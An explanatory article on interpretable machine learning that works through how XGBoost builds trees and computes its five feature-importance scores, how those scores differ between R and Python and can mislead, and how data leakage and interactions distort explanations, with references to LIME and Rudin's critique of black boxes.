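# Interpretable machine learning and black-box models: feature importance in XGBoost and explanation with LIME

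## Why are accurate models hard to explain?

Interpretable machine learning studies how people can find out what a model's answers depend on. Researchers either build models simple enough for a person to read, or run a further calculation to describe the behaviour of a model that nobody can read. Two such calculations are very widely used. XGBoost, a software library that Chen and Guestrin presented in *XGBoost* (2016), builds models out of decision trees and can rank the input variables by the part they play in those trees. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), estimates which inputs mattered for a single answer and works on almost any model that sorts things into classes.

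In machine learning, a model is a rule for turning inputs into an output. For example, a hospital might have a table with one row per patient and one column per feature, such as age, temperature or blood pressure. A model could use these features to predict the probability that a patient has the flu. To train the model, an algorithm takes past patients whose diagnoses are known and adjusts the numbers inside the rule until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. Because the algorithm sets these numbers, even the people who train the model don't automatically know what the finished rule contains.

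### From five terms to a thousand trees

Some trained rules are still easy to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Three conditions about prior arrests add a point each, being 18 to 24 at release adds another, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A short table converts the total into a risk, from 11.9% at minus one point to 95.3% at four. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 50.0%, and a 45-year-old with none scores minus one, a risk of 11.9%. An algorithm chose the features and the points, but anyone can check the sum and see what would change it.

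A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no conditions. Each condition, such as "age at least 60?", sends the patient left or right, either to another condition or to a leaf, which ends the branch and holds the prediction. The tree's depth is the largest number of conditions on any path from the top to a leaf. In a tree of depth 6, each prediction depends on at most 6 conditions, but the whole tree can have 63 conditions and 64 leaves. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path behind a single prediction, so a person may be able to follow every individual prediction without understanding the model as a whole.

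An ensemble combines many trees. In XGBoost the combination is a plain sum, which Chen and Guestrin write as

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list of feature values for patient $i$, each $f_k$ is one tree, and $K$ is the number of trees. The patient lands in exactly one leaf of every tree, and the model adds up the numbers in those leaves. For a yes-or-no question, a fixed formula then turns the total into a probability. With 1,000 trees of depth 6, one patient's prediction can depend on up to 6,000 conditions. Ensembles with this many trees are not unusual, and Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME on ensembles of that size.

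| Model | Conditions behind one prediction | Conditions in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with five terms | 5 | 5 |
| One tree of depth 6 | at most 6 | at most 63 |
| Sum of 1,000 trees of depth 6 | at most 6,000 | at most 63,000 |

Anyone who has the file can print all 63,000 conditions, and each is as simple as "age at least 60". But checking the 6,000 used for one patient would take more than sixteen hours at ten seconds each, and the reader would end up with a thousand small numbers and their total, which would hardly explain the prediction.

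Size alone can make any type of model hard to explain. Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. A linear score with thousands of terms is as far beyond that limit as a large ensemble, even though each of its weights can be inspected. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently readable, because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

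Interactions between features are a separate difficulty, even in tiny models. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Rudin gives a list of three rules, also produced by an algorithm, that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. For someone with two prior offences, being 22 instead of 30 changes the prediction from no arrest to arrest. The same age difference has no effect for someone with no prior offences or with five. No single number can therefore describe how much age counts, even in a model with only three rules. One branch of a depth-6 tree can make six features interact in this way, and the ensemble adds together a thousand such trees.

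Correlated features make a model hard to explain even when there are no interactions. Suppose a clinic weighs every patient on two scales whose readings $w_1$ and $w_2$ almost always agree. Then the formulas $2w_1$, $2w_2$, $w_1 + w_2$ and $5w_1 - 3w_2$ give nearly the same predictions of risk. Someone reading the first formula would conclude that the second scale is irrelevant, while someone reading the last would conclude that a higher reading on it lowers the risk. Rudin notes that this happens in ordinary least-squares regression. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is probably because frail people get vaccinated more often and also fall ill more often, so without those features vaccination partly stands in for frailty.

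### What "black box" and "explanation" mean

Rudin distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. The model may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as the thousand trees are, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it well enough if the company released it.

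An outsider can at least see which features go into an open but complicated model and feed it test cases, but may be unable to do either with a secret model. XGBoost's importance ranking requires the trees themselves, so it can't be used if the model's owner won't share them. LIME only needs to send in altered inputs and read the outputs, so it could run on a secret model as long as the owner allows queries. Rudin also suspects that vendors have a perverse incentive to make secret models complicated, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

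An interpretable model is one that a person can follow directly. Under Lipton's strictest test, someone must be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of such models, uses much the same test and limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that they pass. "Reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and Rudin thinks the definition of interpretability has to vary between fields.

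A post-hoc explanation describes a black-box model after training, without changing it. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation short enough to read therefore leaves something out, so its fidelity, or how closely it matches what the model does, has to be examined.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation, such as XGBoost's feature ranking, covers a whole dataset, while a local one, such as LIME's, covers a single prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Global and local explanations can disagree and both be correct. In Rudin's three rules, prior offences matter a great deal overall, but they play no part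 for a 19-year-old man because the first rule already determines his prediction.

### Why a good test score is not enough

A model that does well in testing may still need explaining. Developers usually test a model by holding back part of the data during training and counting how often the model gets the held-back cases right. This count is a fair measure of future performance only if the future resembles the held-back data and the data contain no shortcut to the answer that will be missing in real use.

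Such a shortcut is called leakage. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case from the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest on the early detection of breast cancer, in which the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe in *Breast Cancer Identification* how they found the leak and won the contest. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer. The cancer rate was 36% among patients with IDs below 20,000, 1% for IDs between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% for IDs above 4,000,000. The organisers had mixed patients from different sources, and later explained that they had combined different periods to get more positive cases. The ID numbers revealed which source each patient came from.

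The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so models that used the shortcut scored better on held-back patients, and testing did not reveal the problem. One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and including a single sick patient disqualified the entry. In the team's own trials, models without the ID typically listed a sick patient within the first 200 or so names. When the ID, a number with no medical content, was added, models listed around 1,100 names before including a sick patient.

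Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations are the remedy, because the leak is very hard to spot from the predictions and the raw data but obvious once "patient ID" appears in the list of reasons. They report a similar catch with a text classifier that scored 94% by relying on words from e-mail headers. Their argument seems right for a leak that has its own column, but it is less convincing for what Perlich and colleagues found next. They checked whether the other 117 features, all computed from the X-ray images, could reveal which ID group a patient belonged to, using only suspicious spots that had turned out to be harmless so that the cancers themselves would not affect the result. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two of the four groups scored 0.865 and 0.75. So deleting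 the ID would not have removed the leak, and explanations of a model trained without it would have been full of image features. Siemens, which supplied the data, had not said what those features meant, and it is hard to see what in such a list would have alarmed a doctor.

In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) ran simple checks on six public collections of mammograms and found that the problem persists. In one part of the Chinese Mammography Database, the serial number in the patient ID predicted malignancy on held-out cases with an AUC of 0.9926, because the file lists patients in long runs of the same diagnosis. A model that sees only pixels cannot read a serial number, so this leak may be harmless for image classifiers. The results for one copy of a Saudi collection are more worrying, because the size and shape of the image file alone separated the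 classes perfectly. Even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions, four crude measures of texture reached an AUC of 0.8625.

Even without leakage, the world can change between testing and use. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of benchmarking on tabular data, illustrates this with fraud detection. An analyst can fairly test a model on a random sample of past transactions if the goal is to find fraud among them. If the goal is to stop fraud in new transactions, the analyst has to test on later ones, because a random sample mixes past and future and makes any model that exploits the overlap look better than it is.

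Using a model sometimes changes the data. Lipton describes a model of death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. This was correct in the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Tests on past patients could not have revealed this problem, because those patients had all received that treatment, but a doctor would have noticed it at once on seeing that the model associated asthma with lower risk.

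### Why tree ensembles remain common

People still use sums of hundreds of trees mostly because they predict well on tables of data and train quickly. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared three families of models on 1,815 datasets and counted how often each came first. Boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, came first on 31.6% of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a large network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, on 34.5%. That is close to a three-way tie, but the researchers left every model on standard settings and included only tables small enough for TabPFN. They also found that boosted trees were much faster than neural networks and did better on data with lopsided distributions, and they recommend trying trees before building something more complex.

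*Beyond IID* tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that pre-trained networks like TabPFN were competitive or ahead on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Older methods, including boosted trees, still led on larger tables and on tasks where the model has to handle whole groups it has never seen, such as patients from a new hospital. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, also rates boosted trees as strong contenders.

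Replacing the trees with one of their strongest rivals would not make the model easier to read. A neural network's weights do not even break down into conditions like "age at least 60". Rudin would object that a readable model can often match the accuracy of all of these models on such data, which is a separate dispute.

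## How does XGBoost build its trees and rank its features?

XGBoost calculates importance scores from records it keeps while building its trees. Each time training adds a condition such as "age at least 60?", XGBoost stores how much the condition improved the fit to the training data and how much data it applied to. To rank the features, XGBoost counts, adds up or averages these records for each one. It doesn't use held-out data or run the finished model, so what the scores mean depends entirely on how training works.

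### Adding one tree at a time

Training needs a loss function, a formula for how bad it is to predict $\hat{y}_i$ when the true value is $y_i$. For a number such as a risk score, the usual choice is squared error, $l = \frac{1}{2}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$. Chen and Guestrin add a penalty for complicated trees, so XGBoost tries to make this total as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i l(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_k \left( \gamma T_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_{j} w_{kj}^2 \right)$$

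Here $T_k$ is the number of leaves in tree $k$, and $w_{kj}$ is the value in its leaf $j$. The user chooses $\gamma$, a fixed penalty for each leaf, and $\lambda$, which sets the penalty on large leaf values. Both penalties discourage the trees from fitting chance patterns in the training data that won't recur in new cases.

There are too many possible trees to compare them all, let alone all sets of a thousand, so XGBoost builds one tree at a time. It leaves the earlier trees unchanged and looks for a new tree whose output, added to theirs, lowers the total as much as possible. This is called gradient boosting, and in effect each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

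Four patients, one for each combination of fever and cough, are enough to show the whole calculation. The patient with both symptoms has a risk of 80, and the others have a risk of 0. Training starts by predicting the average risk, 20, for everyone.

| Patient | True risk | Prediction | $g$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 20 | −60 | 1 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Cough only | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
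| Neither | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The last two columns hold the only information about the patients' errors that XGBoost uses to build the next tree. The gradient $g$ is the first derivative of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises as the prediction goes up. The second derivative $h$ is how quickly that slope changes. For squared error, $g = \hat{y} - y$, which is the signed error, and $h$ is always 1.

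### What number goes in a leaf?

If a new tree adds $w$ to a patient's prediction, the patient's loss changes by about $gw + \frac{1}{2}hw^2$. This formula is exact for squared error and an approximation for other losses, most accurate when $w$ is small. The rest of the procedure uses only $g$ and $h$, not the loss function itself. According to the library's official tutorial, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, this is why users can supply their own loss functions.

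All patients in a leaf receive the same $w$. Write $G$ for the sum of their $g$ values and $H$ for the sum of their $h$ values. The leaf then changes the penalised loss by

$$Gw + \tfrac{1}{2}(H + \lambda)w^2$$

plus the fixed charge $\gamma$. As a function of $w$ this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda}$$

where the change equals $-\frac{1}{2}G^2/(H+\lambda)$. So $G^2/(H+\lambda)$ works as a score for a group of patients. It is high when their errors point in the same direction, because a single number can then correct many of them, and it is zero when their errors cancel out.

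With squared error and $\lambda = 0$, the best leaf value is the average correction that the patients in the leaf need. Raising $\lambda$ pulls the value towards zero, most strongly in small leaves. If the patient with both symptoms is alone in a leaf, the best value is 60 when $\lambda = 0$ and 30 when $\lambda = 1$. With a hundred identical patients in the leaf, $\lambda = 1$ would lower it only to 59.4.

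### How a split earns its gain

A split divides one group of patients into a left group and a right group. Its gain is the improvement in score, the two new groups' scores minus the old group's. Chen and Guestrin also halve the result and subtract the charge for a leaf. With $S$ for the score $G^2/(H+\lambda)$ of a group, that makes

$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{old}}\right) - \gamma$$

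The $\gamma$ is there because a split turns one leaf into two and so adds one leaf to the bill.

In the example, take $\lambda = 0$ and leave out the factor $\frac{1}{2}$ and the $\gamma$ for now. The errors of the four patients sum to zero, so the undivided group has a score of 0. Splitting on fever puts $-60$ and $20$ on one side, for a score of $(-40)^2/2 = 800$, and $20$ and $20$ on the other, for a score of $40^2/2 = 800$. The gain is 1,600. The tree can then split each of the new groups on cough:

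| Split | Patients it divides | New scores | Old score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | all four | 800 + 800 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Cough | the two with fever | 3,600 + 400 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Cough | the two without fever | 400 + 400 | 800 | 0 |

XGBoost makes the first two splits and skips the third because it would achieve nothing. The finished tree has three leaves with the values 60, −20 and −20. Added to the starting prediction of 20, these give risks of 80, 0 and 0, all correct. The two gains sum to 4,800, which equals the initial sum of squared errors, $60^2 + 3 \times 20^2$. Under squared error, the gain without the factor $\frac{1}{2}$ is therefore the amount of squared error that a split removes.

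Cough gets twice as much credit as fever, although the two symptoms affect the risk in the same way. Splitting on cough first would also have gained 1,600, so the first choice was a tie, and choosing cough would have given fever twice as much credit instead. This suggests that gain may be a poor guide to how much a model relies on a feature.

A positive $\lambda$ changes the relative sizes of the gains. With $\lambda = 1$, the fever split gains about 1,067 and the cough split about 1,467, so the cough split's gain is now less than 40% larger, down from 100%. The difference shrinks because the cough split creates leaves with only one patient each, and $\lambda$ affects such small leaves most. The useless third split would now have a gain of about −133.

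XGBoost is greedy. At each point it takes the split that helps most, without considering what later splits could add. This usually works, but the official tutorial warns that it fails in some edge cases. For example, suppose that among the same four patients, the risk is 80 for those with exactly one symptom and 0 for the other two, and training starts from the average of 40. The errors are now $40$, $-40$, $-40$ and $40$. Splitting on either fever or cough puts one error of each sign on both sides, so every score is zero and the gain is zero. Splitting next on the other symptom would gain 3,200 on each side and fit the data perfectly, but XGBoost never makes the first split, so an importance ranking would contain neither feature.

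### Searching through the possible splits

A yes-or-no feature such as fever can divide a group in only one way. A numeric feature such as temperature can divide it between any two neighbouring values, so 1,000 patients with different temperatures allow 999 splits. Chen and Guestrin's exact algorithm checks them all by sorting the patients by temperature and moving through them from lowest to highest. At each step it moves one patient's $g$ and $h$ from the right-hand sums to the left-hand sums and recalculates the score. After doing this for every feature, it keeps the split with the best score.

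Trying every possible threshold becomes too slow, or even impossible, when the data don't fit in the computer's memory. XGBoost can then test only a limited number of candidate thresholds, with roughly equal amounts of data between them. In Chen and Guestrin's test on ten million simulated particle collisions, this approach was as accurate as the exact search when there were enough candidates.

"Equal amounts of data" here means roughly equal sums of $h$ between thresholds, not equal numbers of rows, because each row is weighted by its $h$. Chen and Guestrin show that choosing the new tree is the same problem as minimizing a squared error with these weights. One of the importance scores, cover, also uses sums of $h$.

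Every split in XGBoost has a default direction for rows in which the feature is missing. XGBoost tries both directions and keeps the one with the higher gain. A feature's gain can therefore come partly from which rows lack a value. For example, if doctors order a blood test only for patients they are worried about, a split on the test result can separate those patients from the rest because the rest have no result. The importance score doesn't distinguish this from information in the result itself.

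### Shrinkage and column subsampling

The tree in the example removed the whole error in one step. XGBoost normally takes smaller steps by multiplying every leaf value by a learning rate $\eta$. This technique, called shrinkage, leaves part of the error for later trees and makes the model less dependent on any single tree. XGBoost's parameter list gives 0.3 as the default for $\eta$.

With $\eta = 0.3$, the leaf values 60, −20 and −20 become 18, −6 and −6. The predictions are then 38 for the patient with both symptoms and 14 for everyone else, so 70% of each error remains. If the second tree makes the same two splits, its gains are 784 and 1,568, or 49% of the first tree's, because gain scales with the square of the errors. The third tree's gains are 49% of the second's, and so on. The first five trees therefore account for 97% of the total gain, even if hundreds more follow.

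Shrinkage also makes recorded gains larger than the real improvement. Chen's *updater_histmaker.cc*, part of XGBoost's source code in version 1.5.1, applies the learning rate to the leaf values but not to the gain. The first tree in the example therefore records a gain of 4,800, equal to all of the squared error, but lowers the error by only 2,448. Over many trees, the recorded gains would approach a total of 9,412, nearly twice the original error. Gain can still be used to compare features within this model, because the exaggeration is the same for every split, but a feature's total gain is not the amount of error it eliminated.

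The other precaution is column subsampling, in which XGBoost gives each tree only a random selection of the features. Chen and Guestrin report that users find it even better at preventing overfitting than sampling the rows, and it also saves time. It also affects how credit is divided among the features. Suppose the first tree in the example can use only cough, the second can use only fever, and there is no shrinkage. Each tree then makes one split with a gain of 1,600, so the two features come out equal. But the predictions are worse, because neither tree can represent the fact that the symptoms are dangerous only in combination. The predictions are 60, 20, 20 and −20, and the remaining errors have the pattern on which a greedy search finds no gain, so even a third tree with access to both features could not reduce them.

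### Do reported gains include the factor one half and the penalty?

The paper's formula has a $\frac{1}{2}$ at the front and a $-\gamma$ at the end, but its pseudocode for the split search has neither. The source code shows that the software follows the pseudocode, so that is the version to use when checking a reported gain by hand.

In *updater_histmaker.cc*, XGBoost calculates a split's gain by adding the left and right groups' scores and subtracting the undivided group's score. It stores the gain with the split. The formula for a group's score appears in *split_evaluator.h* (version 3.0.4), which belongs to an add-on for other kinds of processor but implements the same calculation. With the optional extras switched off, the score is $G^2/(H+\lambda)$, with no factor in front.

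The clearest evidence is a test that the developers run on the main code. In XGBoost's *test_evaluate_splits.h*, from version 3.0.0, the developers supply artificial data with $\lambda = 0$ and require the gain to come out as 2.97619. The undivided group has $G = 1$ and $H = 6$. The best split gives one side $G = 2.5$ and $H = 2.5$, and the other $G = -1.5$ and $H = 3.5$. The calculation is

$$\frac{2.5^2}{2.5} + \frac{(-1.5)^2}{3.5} - \frac{1^2}{6} = 2.97619$$

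With the factor $\frac{1}{2}$, the answer would have been 1.488 and the test would have failed. The gains of 1,600 and 3,200 in the fever-and-cough example are therefore on the scale that XGBoost reports. The tutorial's formula gives the same two gains, even though it includes the factor $\frac{1}{2}$, because the tutorial defines squared error without a $\frac{1}{2}$. This doubles both $g$ and $h$, which doubles the score and cancels the factor in the gain.

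The stored gain also leaves out the penalty $\gamma$, which the software uses as a threshold instead. This is why its other name in the parameter list is `min_split_loss`. In Chen's *updater_prune.cc*, also from version 1.5.1, XGBoost first grows the tree and then works upwards from the leaves, removing splits whose stored gain is below the threshold. It only considers a split when both of its branches lead directly to leaves.

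With $\gamma = 2{,}000$, XGBoost keeps the cough split in the example because its gain of 3,200 is above the threshold. It also keeps the fever split, which gained only 1,600, because the cough split is below it in the tree. With $\gamma = 4{,}000$, XGBoost removes the cough split first and then the fever split, which no longer has a split below it. The paper's formula halves the gain, so a given $\gamma$ is only half as strict in the software as in the paper. At $\gamma = 2{,}000$, the formula would remove the cough split, since $1{,}600 - 2{,}000$ is negative.

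The factor $\frac{1}{2}$ would change every gain in the same proportion, and $\gamma$ is 0 by default, so leaving them out doesn't affect most rankings. But XGBoost doesn't subtract $\gamma$ even when someone sets it high. Subtracting it would then lower the scores of features with many small splits far more than those of features with a few large ones.

### The five scores

XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five kinds of feature importance for tree models. All five are based on which feature each split uses, the split's gain, and its cover, which measures how much data reaches the split.

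- `weight` is the number of splits that use the feature, in all trees together.
- `total_gain` is the sum of the gains of those splits.
- `gain` is their average gain, or `total_gain` divided by `weight`.
- `total_cover` is the sum of their covers.
- `cover` is their average cover.

"Split count" is a clearer name than "weight", because Chen and Guestrin use "weight" for the numbers in the leaves. XGBoost also has a setting called `min_child_weight`, which concerns neither leaf values nor split counts.

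Here are all five for the fever-and-cough model after two trees, with $\eta = 0.3$ and fever on top both times:

| Feature | `weight` | `total_gain` | `gain` | `total_cover` | `cover` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2 | 2,384 | 1,192 | 8 | 4 |
| Cough | 2 | 4,768 | 2,384 | 4 | 2 |

Cough has the higher gain, fever has the higher cover, and the two have the same split count. Fever has the higher cover only because each tree splits on it first. All four patients reach the fever split, but only the two with fever reach the cough split.

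### What cover measures

In this example, cover is a number of patients, but it is not always a count of rows. For each point in a tree, XGBoost stores the sum of the second derivatives $h$, which equals the number of rows only when every $h$ is 1, as with squared error. The R package's description of cover as a "metric of the number of observation related to this feature" leaves out this condition.

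The difference is visible in a dataset that many XGBoost tutorials use, where the task is to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous. All 6,513 mushrooms in the training data reach the first split of the first tree, but the cover of that split is 1,628.25.

The explanation lies in the loss function for yes-or-no questions. XGBoost turns the sum of the leaf values, $\hat{y}$, into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\hat{y}})$. The derivatives of the loss are then

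$$g = p - y, \qquad h = p(1 - p)$$

If training starts from a probability of one half for every mushroom, each mushroom has $h = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the total for all 6,513 mushrooms is $6{,}513 \times 0.25 = 1{,}628.25$.

The second derivative is largest at a probability of one half and falls as the model becomes more certain. It is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.0099 at 0.99 or 0.01. If training brought every mushroom to 0.99 or 0.01, the first split of the next tree would have a cover of only about 64, although all 6,513 mushrooms would still pass through it. For a classifier, cover therefore gives more weight to rows that the model is still unsure about. A split in an early tree has a much higher cover than an identical split in a late one, and two groups of the same size can have very different covers.

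The same sums limit where XGBoost can split. *updater_histmaker.cc* accepts a split only if the sum of $h$ on each side is at least `min_child_weight`. When that setting is 1, a group needs four mushrooms if their predicted probability is 0.5, but 102 if it is 0.99. Later trees can therefore make fine distinctions only among cases whose predictions are still uncertain, and they split mostly on features that help with those cases.

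### How the scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose a heart disease model uses the feature "previous heart attack" in one split with a gain of 100, and age in fifty splits with a gain of 10 each.

| Feature | `weight` | `gain` | `total_gain` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous heart attack | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Age | 50 | 10 | 500 |

Age is 50 times as important as a previous heart attack by split count and 5 times as important by total gain, but a previous heart attack is 10 times as important as age by average gain. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Split count measures only how often the trees use a feature, while average gain measures only how much a split on that feature reduces the loss on average.

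This pattern could easily arise in practice. Once a tree has split on a yes-or-no feature, splitting on it again within the same branch is useless, but the tree can keep dividing the same patients by age, at 50, 60 and 70. Gains also shrink from tree to tree, so a feature that the model uses until the end of training accumulates many low-gain splits, which raise its split count and lower its average gain.

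Average gain is hard to recommend as a ranking because it can fall when a feature contributes more to the fit. Suppose the heart-attack feature gets a second split, with a gain of 20. Its total gain rises from 100 to 120, but its average gain falls from 100 to 60. Total gain can't fall when a feature gets another split, since XGBoost keeps only splits with positive gain. For ranking features by their contribution to training, total gain seems the most sensible of the five measures.

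The ranking by total gain would also change if the software followed the paper's formula exactly and subtracted $\gamma$ from every recorded gain. With $\gamma = 9$, all fifty splits on age would still pass the threshold, but age's total gain would fall to 50, below the heart-attack feature's 91.

Totals also depend on the units of the target. If the hospital in the fever-and-cough example recorded risk as 0.8 instead of 80, every gain would be 10,000 times smaller. With $\lambda = 0$, the ranking and the proportions would stay the same, but the raw gains of the two models would not be comparable. It is therefore common to report shares, though the R and Python versions of XGBoost differ on this point.

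### "Gain" in R and in Python

XGBoost has packages for R and Python. The trees and the records are the same in both, but "gain" has a different meaning in each.

In the R package, `xgb.importance` returns a table of three scores for each feature: Gain, Cover and Frequency. According to XGBoost's *Feature importance*, the documentation for version 3.3.0, Gain is each feature's fractional contribution based on the *total* gain of its splits. The code in XGBoost's *R/xgb.importance.R* matches this description. The function fetches the split count, `total_gain` and `total_cover`, divides each by its sum over all features, and sorts the table by Gain. In the heart disease example, age has 500 of the total gain of 600, so its Gain is 83% and it ranks first.

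The current API reference for the Python package defines `gain` as the *average* gain per split and lists `total_gain` as a separate option. Someone who reads about Gain in an R tutorial and then asks for `gain` in Python gets a different score and, in this example, the opposite ranking.

The Python package adds a second complication, because its functions don't all use the same score by default. The function `get_score` returns the split count by default, as it already did in an earlier edition of XGBoost's *Python API Reference*. The plotting function `plot_importance` also uses the split count. Many users train their models through a second interface, which imitates scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. Those models have a `feature_importances_` attribute, which for trees defaults to average gain, as the software company MLJAR explains in its guide *Xgboost Feature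 Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*.

The attribute also rescales the scores to sum to one, which makes average gains look like shares of a whole. In the example, the averages of 100 and 10 become 0.91 and 0.09. A previous heart attack accounts for only 17% of the gain. Its score of 0.91 is its share of the sum of the two averages, which isn't a meaningful total.

| Function or attribute | Default score | Previous heart attack | Age |
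|---|---|---|---|
| R: `xgb.importance` | share of total gain | 17% | 83% |
| Python: `get_score` | split count | 1 | 50 |
| Python: `plot_importance` | split count | 1 | 50 |
| Python: `feature_importances_` | average gain, rescaled | 0.91 | 0.09 |

So a Python user can print `feature_importances_`, then draw the chart for the same model, and see the order reversed. R users are less likely to see this mismatch because XGBoost's R plotting functions draw the Gain column by default.

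Old results need extra care because XGBoost's default importance score has changed. According to a thread on XGBoost's forum, *What is the feature importance method for the Sklearn XGBoost?*, `feature_importances_` was then the number of splits on each feature divided by the total number of splits. The same line of code can therefore rank features differently in different versions of the library, even if the trees are identical. Readers can't tell which score a published chart labelled only "XGBoost feature importance" shows unless the authors name the score or give both the code and the version.

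The Python function `get_score` leaves out any feature that no split uses, so the ranking for a model with 118 inputs can have far fewer than 118 entries. Changing a missing feature can't affect any prediction. This is the only fully reliable conclusion about the model that can be drawn from the ranking. A missing feature may still carry information, as the example of patients with exactly one symptom showed.

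When there are more than two classes, XGBoost usually builds a separate tree for each class in every round. With three species of flower, for example, trees 1, 4, 7 and so on belong to the first species. The R function ranks features across all the trees by default, but it can also rank them using only the trees for one species. This is useful when a feature is decisive for a single rare class, because its gain there may be small compared with the gains from the common classes.

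XGBoost can also boost linear models instead of trees. These have no splits to count, so `weight` refers to the model's coefficients. According to the R documentation, ranking features this way only makes sense if they are on the same scale. For example, the coefficient for height is 100 times larger if the data are in metres than if they are in centimetres, although the predictions are the same. Trees don't have this problem, because "taller than 1.8 metres" and "taller than 180 centimetres" divide the patients in the same way and have the same gain.

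## Does a higher importance score mean that the model relies more on the feature?

A higher score does not always mean that the model relies more on the feature, because a feature's gain can fall when the model depends on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees. One is the fever-and-cough tree from the previous section, in which fever had a gain of 1,600 and cough a gain of 3,200. The other adds 10 points of risk for everyone with a cough.

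| Patient | Original risk | Changed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Cough matters more in the changed model. It adds 90 points to the risk of a patient with a fever, up from 80, and 10 points to the risk of a patient without one, up from zero. Fever still adds 80 points for patients with a cough and nothing for patients without one.

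Training now starts from an average risk of 25, so the errors are −65, 25, 15 and 25. XGBoost splits on cough first because that gains 2,500, while splitting on fever would gain 1,600. It then splits the patients with a cough on fever, which gains 3,200. Cough's gain has fallen from 3,200 to 2,500 and fever's has doubled to 3,200, although only cough became more important. Adding trees doesn't correct this, because shrinkage reduces all the errors by the same proportion, so every later tree repeats the same splits.

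### Why the lower split gets more credit

In the original model, patients with a fever have an average risk of 40 and patients without one have a risk of 0. This difference accounts for 1,600 of the 4,800 points of squared error. Cough makes the same difference to average risk, which accounts for another 1,600. The remaining 1,600 comes from the interaction between the symptoms, since neither is dangerous without the other.

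The symptom at the top of the tree gets only its own 1,600, because each side of that split still mixes patients with and without the other symptom. The lower split covers only patients who have the first symptom, so it removes its own 1,600 and the whole interaction.

In the changed model, cough's own share grows to 2,500 and the other two shares stay at 1,600. But cough is now at the top of the tree, so the credit for the interaction moves to fever. Cough therefore gains 900 points from its own share but loses the 1,600 from the interaction. If each symptom received half of the interaction, both would have 2,400 in the original model, and cough would lead by 3,300 to 2,400 in the changed one.

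Lundberg and colleagues call a measure consistent if a feature's score never falls when a change to the model gives that feature a larger impact. Gain and split count both fail this test. In their version of the trees, tiny differences in risk preserve the otherwise useless third split, so cough has two splits and fever one in the original model, and these counts are swapped in the changed model. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) had already used the same pair of trees to make this point.

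This example, with two trees and four patients, shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. The reversal required an interaction as large as fever's own effect and a change in the order of the splits. With column subsampling, the order varies from tree to tree, which probably spreads importance somewhat more evenly across the features.

### Why features with many values score too high

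Gain can also be high for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the clinic numbers the four original patients from 1 to 4 in the order of the table and includes this ID as a feature. The split "ID below 2" puts the patient with both symptoms on one side (score 3,600) and the other three on the other (score 1,200). Its gain is 4,800, three times that of a first split on fever or cough. XGBoost would use this split, fit the data perfectly with it alone, and leave both symptoms out of the ranking.

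This could easily happen by chance. If the clinic numbered its patients at random, the sick patient would come first or last half of the time, and one split on the ID would separate that patient from the rest. The ID offers three possible splits and fever offers only one. With a thousand patients, the ID would offer 999, and the best of so many useless splits often looks good by chance.

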